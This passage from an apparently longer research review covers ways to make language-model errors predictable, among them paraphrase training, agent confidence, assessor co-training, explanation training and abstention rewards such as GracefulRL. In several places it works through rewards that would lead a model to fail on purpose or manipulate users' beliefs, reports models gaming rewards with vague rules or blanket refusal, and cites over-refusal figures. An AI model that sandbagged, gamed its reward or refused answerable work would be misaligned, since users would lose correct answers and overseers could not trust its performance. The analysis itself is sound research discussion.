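The ten-out-of-ten rule exaggerates the effect of wording. If GPT-5 had failed each request independently 4.1% of the time, it would have passed 66% of the groups. It passed more than that, so its failures cluster in certain groups, which suggests that the task matters as well as the wording. But if the variants were as easy as the originals, GPT-5 failed on average only about two requests in each group it didn't pass. Users who saw one of these failures could not conclude that the model was unable to do the task.

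Dong and colleagues then fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on similar groups of requests, using correct answers from a larger model. The share of groups it passed rose steadily to over 45%, while training on unrelated instructions slightly lowered that share. The training and test requests were variations on the same originals, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so the gain might not extend to new tasks.

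Generating several answers and using a program to select one that met the requirements worked better. With three answers per request, Qwen3-4B passed more groups than the best open model in the comparison, Llama 3.3 70B, did with one. This method only works where a program can check whether an answer is correct.

*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) trains models for stability across paraphrases without collecting any. The method looks for a small change to the model's internal representation of a question that makes its answer worse, then trains the model to answer well despite that change. This improved average performance across paraphrases for several kinds of model.

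A developer can also directly reward a model for giving similar answers to paraphrases of the same question. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) does this for systems that look up documents before they answer, using generated paraphrases that all have the same correct answer.

Rewarding agreement can encourage a model to be consistently wrong. Suppose a model answers six of ten paraphrases correctly and gives the same wrong answer to the other four, so about 47% of the pairs of answers agree. If the reward is accuracy plus μ times agreement, the model gets 0.6 + 0.47μ. If it gave the wrong answer every time, it would get μ, which is higher when μ is above about 1.1. Users might find the consistent failure easier to learn, but they would lose six correct answers.

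### Agents whose failures show late

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested whether users could get an early warning that an agent will fail. Agents searched the web for answers to hard research questions and stated their confidence at every step. The study ran five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, eight times on each question, and also calculated measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the models assigned to their own words.

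At the end of a run, stated confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. Halfway through, no signal averaged above 0.60. Flagging every run with confidence below 80% at that point would have produced a set in which 68% of runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs. Users also can't tell when a run is halfway, because the researchers could measure progress only after the run had ended.

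The agents often switched lines of search, on average 8.5 times per run in one set of questions, so their confidence halfway through was often about a path they later abandoned. Failures were easier to predict in command-line coding tasks, where three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. Coding agents switched direction less often, and because they change files as they work, they can't leave early mistakes behind as easily.

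By contrast, Kaddour and colleagues' agents tended to give more informative estimates before a task than after it. The two studies used different tasks and asked for the estimates in different ways, so the best time to ask may depend on the task.

Training agents to fail more predictably could backfire. Rewarding them for being predictable early in a run would favour agents that stick to their first plan, even though changing plans can rescue a run. With the same number of steps, Li and colleagues got more right answers by letting runs finish and restarting the low-confidence ones than by interrupting runs midway.

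### Answers with no single correct version

To shape an error region, a developer needs a way to decide which answers are errors. Dong and colleagues used requirements that a program can check, but an article can have the right length and still be useless. To judge qualities that a program can't check, developers often use a *reward model*, which is trained on people's ratings to score answers.

A reward model may give two versions of an answer different scores even though they mean the same thing. Some apparent errors would then be mistakes in the scoring, and users could not learn to foresee them. *reWordBench* (2025) reduces this problem by training the reward model *R* to minimize

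(*R*(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + α(*R*(*x*, *y*) − *R*(*x*, *ỹ*))²,

where *y* is an answer to prompt *x*, *s* is its score in the training data and *ỹ* is a paraphrase of *y*. The second term penalizes different scores for the two versions. Although the training used only paraphrases, the reward models also became more robust to other kinds of change. The developer still has to decide how low a score counts as an error, and users may disagree with that choice.

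Users also can't predict the exact text of an open-ended answer. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model's explanation is that its news summaries include the key event. A reader can infer that its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but not how the summary will describe it. Tests for such tasks therefore have to measure whether users can predict particular properties of an answer.

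### Adding difficulty to the loss

A developer could describe a language model's inputs in countless ways, but every question can be described by how hard people expect it to be. Zhou and colleagues propose adding difficulty concordance to the training loss, along with a term for wrong answers that people accept as correct. This would need much larger datasets recording how hard people expect questions to be and how they judge answers. Developers could use these datasets to train AI supervisors, which would then guide the model's training.

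Zhou and colleagues leave the formula open. One option is to penalize the square of the spread, *S*² = 2*M* − Ψ², from the generality metric. If the rest of the loss counts errors equally at every difficulty, an error at difficulty *h* then has a weight of

1 + 2λ(Ψ − *h*),

where Ψ is the model's capability and λ is the strength of the penalty. The table shows the weights for a model that is 80% accurate on questions with difficulties from 0 to 10, so that Ψ is 8.

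| λ | Error on the easiest question | Error at difficulty 5 | Error on the hardest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 4 | −1 |

With a mild penalty, an error on the easiest question counts a little over twice as much as one on the hardest. When λ is 0.25, training gives the model no reward for solving the hardest question, and when λ is 0.5, it rewards wrong answers to that question. The developer can prevent both problems by keeping every question's weight above zero.

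Even with safe weights, the penalty may have little effect. Yan and colleagues found that putting extra weight on certain errors helped little or made things worse in their tests of compatible updates. Strong language models also make few errors on easy questions, so training would have few examples to correct.

Collecting human estimates of difficulty is expensive, and asking a language model for them may not work. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that models misjudged which questions people find hard, and larger models weren't reliably better. The models' estimates were closer to one another than to the human results, so averaging them would not solve the problem. Models also seem to be poor at judging which problems are hard for themselves. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. They could identify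 the very hardest problems, but their other ratings were only weakly related to their own success.

Models' internal activity may be a better source of difficulty labels. A developer could ask people how hard a few thousand questions look, then train a probe, like those of Lugoloobi and Russell, to label the rest. Their probes, though, predicted students' results, not how hard questions look to users.

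Moros-Daval, a coauthor of Zhou and colleagues' study, is instead working on models that decline to answer when they are unsure, and takes difficulty into account when judging how well this works (*How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, 2025).

### Training a model together with its assessor

An assessor can find its own features, so a developer doesn't have to choose them in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest developing a language model and an assessor as a pair, although they trained only assessors, for existing models. Joint training could repeat four steps:

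1. Run the model on questions with known answers and mark the results.
2. Train the assessor to predict these marks from the questions.
3. Keep the assessor fixed and reward the model for being right and for matching the assessor's predictions.
4. Return to the first step, because the assessor's predictions become outdated as the model changes.

The reward in the third step could be

*y* − μ(*a* − *y*)²,

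where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *a* is the assessor's predicted chance of success, and μ sets how much predictability matters. Suppose μ is 2 and the assessor gives the model a 20% chance. A right answer then earns −0.28 and a wrong one −0.08, so the model does better by failing. If μ is below 1, a right answer always earns more.

The developer could instead score only the answers that the assessor accepts, rewarding right ones and penalizing wrong ones. The model would then gain nothing by deliberately getting rejected answers wrong, but it would also have no incentive to improve them. If the assessor rejected all answers to law questions early in training, the model might never learn law, so some of the training should reward right answers regardless of what the assessor predicts.

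The assessor also has to be simple if users are to learn the model's error region. A complicated assessor could push the model towards a region that only the assessor can identify. Restricting the assessor to short rules about demand levels would be closer to the parsimony penalty for classifiers.

### Explanations that help predict other answers

Users can use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to other questions. Suppose a model answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A user would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, its explanation has misled the user about how it answers questions, even though the second answer is right. *Counterfactual simulatability* measures how well an explanation helps someone predict such answers.

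Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied this idea to the reasoning that models write before they answer. Their main experiments worked as follows:

1. Ask a model a question with two options and a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of them. Ask again without the hint.
2. Show a second model, the *simulator*, the question with the hint and the first model's reasoning and answer. The simulator predicts the answer without the hint.
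3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning until the simulator gets it right, with at most ten tries.
4. Train the first model to produce more of the reasoning that led to correct predictions and less of the reasoning that didn't.

The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Before training, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The training teaches the model to disclose when it has followed a hint, not to ignore hints, so a user who reads the disclosure knows that the answer is only as reliable as the hint.

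The benefit was much smaller for ordinary related questions, such as those asking for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, but not at all on general knowledge questions. On two of the four datasets in the main comparison, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning. Training on hints also didn't carry over to ordinary questions. The model usually lost 1 or 2 points of accuracy, which the researchers suspect could be prevented by rewarding correct answers as well.

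In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to state rules about their own behaviour. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe in two or three sentences how it handles a type of request, such as one that encourages discrimination, and separately gave it requests of that type. The same model then judged whether each response fitted the rule. Reinforcement learning rewarded a better fit, changing either the rules (*explanation training*) or the responses (*behaviour training*).

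To test the rules, the researchers had another model write requests that Llama should refuse under its own rule. Llama refused 36% of them before explanation training and 92% afterwards. It also complied with 99% of the requests that it would accept under its rule. Behaviour training reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

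Behaviour training comes close to training a language model towards a simple boundary, because it adjusts the model to fit a description that a person could remember. The description uses ordinary language instead of a fixed list of features. But the boundary separates refusals from other responses, not errors from right answers. If a model stated that it is often wrong about medieval dates, explanation training could make that statement more accurate, but behaviour training would reward the model for getting medieval dates wrong. A developer should therefore penalize errors outside the stated region without rewarding errors inside it.

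Pres and colleagues also saw models game the reward, often by ending up with vague rules like "be safe", which fit almost any response. A model is also perfectly consistent if its stated rule is to refuse everything and it does. To prevent this, the researchers asked for specific conditions in each rule and penalized unnecessary refusals. They also had the judging model score responses from several conflicting ethical viewpoints, since vague rules should produce more disagreement among them. The training data also has to include cases on both sides of the boundary between complying and refusing. Qwen3-8B complied with almost everything, so there were few refusals to test its refusal rules against.

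*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports weaker results for explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Five language models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, tried to predict how changes to a prompt would affect another model's behaviour. Explanations from models without special training did not help the predictors. Explanations from trained models helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false. Such claims might mislead users too.

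These experiments used language models to make the predictions, so they don't show whether people would benefit. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a way to test this, in which people predict a model's behaviour before and after seeing its explanations.

### Rewarding a model for matching users' beliefs

A developer could try to model what users believe and train the language model to succeed where they expect it to, instead of choosing a measure of simplicity. Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict how people's beliefs change after they see one answer, but used it only to evaluate models. To use it in training, a developer would need a version that estimates the belief itself. The language model would answer one question, the program would estimate how likely people now think the model is to answer another question correctly, and the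 reward would depend on whether the model does.

Their score, weighted generalized accuracy, would be a dangerous reward because it also gives points for wrong answers that people expected. If α is 4 and people give the model a 50% chance of being right, a right answer earns 0.5 points and a wrong one earns 2. With this α, the model would learn to fail wherever people give it less than an 80% chance.

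Rewarding the model with what the user earns avoids this problem, because a wrong answer earns nothing if the user doesn't rely on it. But the model could still shape users' beliefs by failing on purpose. In the earlier calculus example, a user saw a model solve a multivariable problem, trusted it with single-variable problems it couldn't solve, and lost 100 cents overall. If the model failed the multivariable problems on purpose, the user would trust it only with arithmetic and earn 240 cents. Learning single-variable calculus would raise earnings to 400 cents, but failing on purpose may be easier to learn.

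A model could also influence users through the way it writes, for example by sounding less sure than it should. The wording of an answer can't affect the output of Vafa and colleagues' program, because its only inputs are the two questions and whether the first answer was right. This also means the program can't detect when the wording would sway a real user. A program that used the whole answer would be more realistic, but the language model could learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

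People's beliefs will also change as they use better models, so the developer would have to update the program. This should be fairly cheap. BERT predicted belief changes better than larger and newer language models did. Vafa and colleagues paid respondents $2.50 for every 15 pairs of questions, so paying respondents for another survey of the same size would cost around $4,000.

With any of these rewards, the developer should keep testing the model on questions it could solve before training. If it starts to fail on them, training may have made it more predictable by removing useful abilities.

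## Training language models to decline where they would fail

A language model can show users where it would fail by declining the questions it would get wrong. Users then don't have to foresee or detect those wrong answers. Training for this kind of *abstention* also avoids a danger of several signals in the previous section, which could reward a model for failing, because the model always earns less reward for a wrong answer than for declining.

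### When a model should decline

Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, *c* for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, with *c* between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*,

while declining always earns *c*. The best policy therefore answers only when *p* is greater than *c*.

With *c* = 0.3, the model should answer a question that it has a 50% chance of getting right. With *c* = 0.8, it should decline that question and answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. An 80% chance is also the break-even point in the Marvin game.

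The table shows a model that has a 95% chance of being right on each of 50 questions, a 50% chance on each of 30 and a 10% chance on each of 20. The last column applies the game's payoffs, and the model earns and loses nothing when it declines.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Total earnings, cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 35.5 | 0 | −310 |
| 0.3 | 62.5 | 17.5 | 20 | −30 |
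| 0.8 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 150 |

Raising *c* from 0.3 to 0.8 removes 15 wrong answers and 15 right ones, which is worthwhile at the game's stakes but not if wrong answers do little harm.

The rule also depends on how well the model estimates *p*. If it estimates *p* at 95% for questions it gets right only half the time, it will answer them at either setting, and users will see no sign of the risk.

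### How models came to guess

Early language models often gave no usable answer. Zhou and colleagues counted both explicit refusals and text that failed to address the question as avoidance, so some of the avoidance was accidental. Models trained further to follow instructions avoided fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers much more often. Avoidance generally did not rise with difficulty, so users could not expect a model to decline the questions that were too hard for it. Zhou and colleagues partly blamed developers who wanted models that were "never evasive".

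Other researchers were already trying to teach models to decline. R-Tuning (2023) uses specially built training data to teach a model to answer when it is confident and refuse when it is uncertain. In 2024, Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for rejecting questions outside its knowledge.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that standard tests work against such efforts. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the rule above with *c* = 0, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to favour models that guess.

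Kalai and colleagues also explain why users can't foresee some errors. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to make up at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training. Users can't tell how often a fact appeared in the data, so they can't predict from a question whether the model is likely to make up the answer. But the model may still be able to decline to answer, and for this reason OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable.

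One proposal is to state the scoring rule in each test question. For example, a question could include the instruction to answer only if more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right answer earns 1.

### How often recent models decline

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to show how scoring models by accuracy rewards guessing.

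*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* then tested four leading models from late 2025 on the same questions, with and without a simple safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and declines if its two answers disagree. The percentages in the table are calculated from the scores the paper reports.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Declined, with safeguard |
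|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The safeguard removed more wrong answers than right ones, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For all four models, the safeguard is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

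When the researchers told the models how much credit they would get for declining, the models declined more often as the credit rose, but not often enough. With credit of 0.75 or 0.9, all four would have scored higher without the safeguard by declining every question.

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, showed the same weakness on another test of factual knowledge. According to Live in the Future, its 57% accuracy was the highest recorded, but when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten.

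A model can also warn users by hedging, with a phrase such as "I think". In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so hedging only weakly distinguished wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.56). When models answered questions that left out information they needed, they mentioned the gap or stated an assumption only 6% of the time.

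### Training a model to fail gracefully

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from the 1, *c*, 0 reward and found that standard reinforcement learning often fails to reach the best policy. In one test, a small network could either try to solve a maze or walk to an easily reached safe square. The network soon went to the safe square every time if doing so earned 0.3 or more, but stopped going there at all if it earned 0.1.

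Early in training, most attempts fail, so declining earns more. As the model comes to decline nearly every time, it makes too few attempts to learn that it could succeed. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks towards zero as any one outcome becomes almost certain. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

(1 − *c*) log(chance of a right answer) + *c* log(1 − chance of a wrong answer).

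The first term falls without limit as right answers become rare, so training keeps pushing the model to find them. The second term penalizes wrong answers but does not penalize declining to answer.

The model makes 32 attempts at each question, and a right answer counts for more when it is rare. Suppose that *c* is 0.4 and the model is right twice, declines 10 times and is wrong 20 times. With the researchers' settings, each right answer has 7.5 times the weight of each refusal, compared with 2.5 times under the plain reward.

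This formula leads to a slightly different policy from the plain reward. Suppose that *c* is 0.8 and a model is right on half of its attempts at a question but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its best policy is to always decline under the plain reward, but to answer 40% of the time under the new formula. Users would then find it hard to predict whether the model will answer that question.

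Arora and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 17,000 maths problems. Each problem came with one of five instructions, each with its own value of *c*. For *c* = 0, the instruction was to attempt an answer even when unsure, and for *c* = 0.8, it was to be careful and avoid guessing. Each model therefore learned five levels of caution, which a user can choose among by changing one sentence.

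On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut the larger model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered its success rate by 3.1 percentage points. The drop in successes is small compared with the errors avoided, but the model originally solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so it lost at least a seventh of its correct answers.

The remaining answers were still unreliable. The cautious model solved at most 17.8% of the problems and got 8.9% wrong, so at least a third of its answers were wrong. A policy that answered only when its chance of success was above 80% would be wrong less than a fifth of the time. At the Marvin game's stakes, a user who accepted every answer would lose money, though far less than with the model in its most optimistic setting.

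The larger model solved more problems at the same error rate each time its training was doubled, from 200 steps to 400 and then to 800. A developer may therefore be able to recover the success lost to caution by training the model for longer.

They also tested the larger model on AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions that rest on a false premise. The score, F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its refusals that are on unanswerable questions. It rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a similar Qwen model with ordinary training. However, 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would score about 0.62 on the whole set. Declining an answerable question that is too hard for the model also counts as a mistake.

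In one task, caution also raised the success rate. The researchers trained a model to play Minesweeper and counted a game as declined if it ended without the model hitting a mine or clearing the board. With *c* = 0.5, the model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% when only winning earned a reward. The model rewarded only for winning hit more mines late in the game, when a risky move was often its only chance of winning. The researchers suspect that learning to stay safe also led the cautious model to positions that were easier to win from.

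Arora and colleagues did not test agents on coding or other long tasks, where a wrong action can do more damage and a safe way to give up may be harder to define.

### Other ways to reward caution

*KARL* (2026) also reports the same problem with fixed rewards for declining. Models could fall into an "abstention trap" early in training, because when every attempt at a question was either wrong or a refusal, training could only favour refusing. The paper also reports that rewarding only right answers made a model more accurate but quickly eliminated its refusals.

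*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets a separate reward for each question when training agents that search the web. It estimates the model's chance *p* of answering the question correctly and bases the reward for declining on 1 − *p*. Without further adjustment, the model should answer when *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or above 50%. The method also lowers this reward for declining when the model declines too much and raises it when the model declines too little.

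*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for declining could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) reports that TruthRL, an earlier method with three reward levels, also reduced hallucinations. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model decline partway through its reasoning instead of finishing a hopeless attempt first.

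A model can also give every answer a confidence score and leave the user to decide which answers to accept. RLCR, a method that Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with the reward

*y* − (*y* − *q*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A model earns most by stating its true chance of being right, *p*, in which case its average reward is *p*². It therefore still gains by becoming more accurate. The user can choose a threshold for accepting answers after training, which avoids fixing *c* in advance.

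In Arora and colleagues' tests, GracefulRL gave more correct answers than RLCR at the same error rate. The larger RLCR model's accuracy on AIME peaked about 400 steps into training and then fell, although its confidence scores generally kept improving. The smaller RLCR model used only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Arora and colleagues ran RLCR as a comparison for their own method, so RLCR's developers might have got better results with it.

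### Foreseeing what a model will decline

Declining protects users once they have asked a question, but it doesn't by itself let them predict which questions the model will decline. This matters little if the user only loses a few seconds. But someone who gives an agent a long task may wait hours before it gives up, and a manager needs to know in advance how much work a model will leave for people.

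Users should find refusals easier to learn from than errors, because they can notice a refusal without knowing the right answer. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who never saw the right answers failed to learn that an assistant was always wrong. Still, users can learn where a model declines only if its refusals follow a pattern they can see.

GracefulRL doesn't reward such a pattern. It teaches a model to decline questions it is likely to get wrong, and the set of questions it declines may be as complicated as the set it would otherwise have answered wrongly. In the published examples, the Qwen model's reasons for declining included a result that failed a check and a technique it couldn't recall. These problems came up only during the attempt, so a user could not have seen them in the question.

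A developer could also penalize the complexity of the region where a model declines. The model might then have to decline some questions it could answer, but it wouldn't have to give more wrong answers. This avoids the main objection to simplifying an error region by adding errors. Pres and colleagues' behaviour training is close to this, but they applied it to requests such as harmful ones, not to questions the model would get wrong.

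No published experiment appears to test whether people can learn which questions a model declines.

### Whether people trust the remaining answers more

If a model declines where it is likely to fail, its remaining answers deserve more trust. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people trust those answers more. The 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an option before seeing any advice. One group's AI always gave advice. The other group read that their AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it gave no advice on two of the first six decisions.

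The researchers then measured how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions. Among the 115 who rated their own financial skills highest, the share was 38.2% with the AI that always advised and 53.3% with the one that sometimes declined. Among the others, the shares were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect of declining differed significantly between the two groups. Participants who rated their skills highest also found the selective AI less tiring, which may explain why they were more willing to follow its recommendations.

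Where the selective AI declined, the other AI recommended an option the participant hadn't chosen, even if the participant's first choice was just as good. Some self-rated experts may have lost patience with this unnecessary advice, which would widen the gap between the groups.

The experiment can't show whether people learned a pattern, because the AI declined at random. Its advice was also always good, so accepting more of it was an improvement. With a real model, people who accepted more advice could also accept more wrong answers.

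In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people did not trust an AI more when it declined some questions. They showed 599 people an AI's responses to 18 factual questions. The AI declined none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and half of its other answers were wrong. People did not rate those answers as more accurate when the AI sometimes declined, and they were right not to, because half were wrong in every group. The experiment therefore does not show whether people would notice if a model declined mostly where it would have failed.

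### The costs of declining

A model that declines too readily refuses questions it could have answered correctly. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it answered but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered. The right level of caution also differs between users. A student checking a guess may want an answer that is 40% likely to be right, while a doctor choosing a dose may not want one that is 90% likely. Instructions like those in GracefulRL let users choose the level of caution, but only if they know how serious a mistake would be for them.

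Users may also prefer a model that always answers. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants were most satisfied with right answers, less satisfied with wrong ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. The participants had no personal stake in the questions, so people who had to act on the answers might judge differently.

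When the AI declined two questions, explaining that it had found too little information, or conflicting information, raised satisfaction with its refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it declined four, the increase, from 1.24 to 1.41, was not statistically significant. If developers train a model on satisfaction ratings like these, they will reward it for guessing, even if a separate part of its training rewards it for declining.
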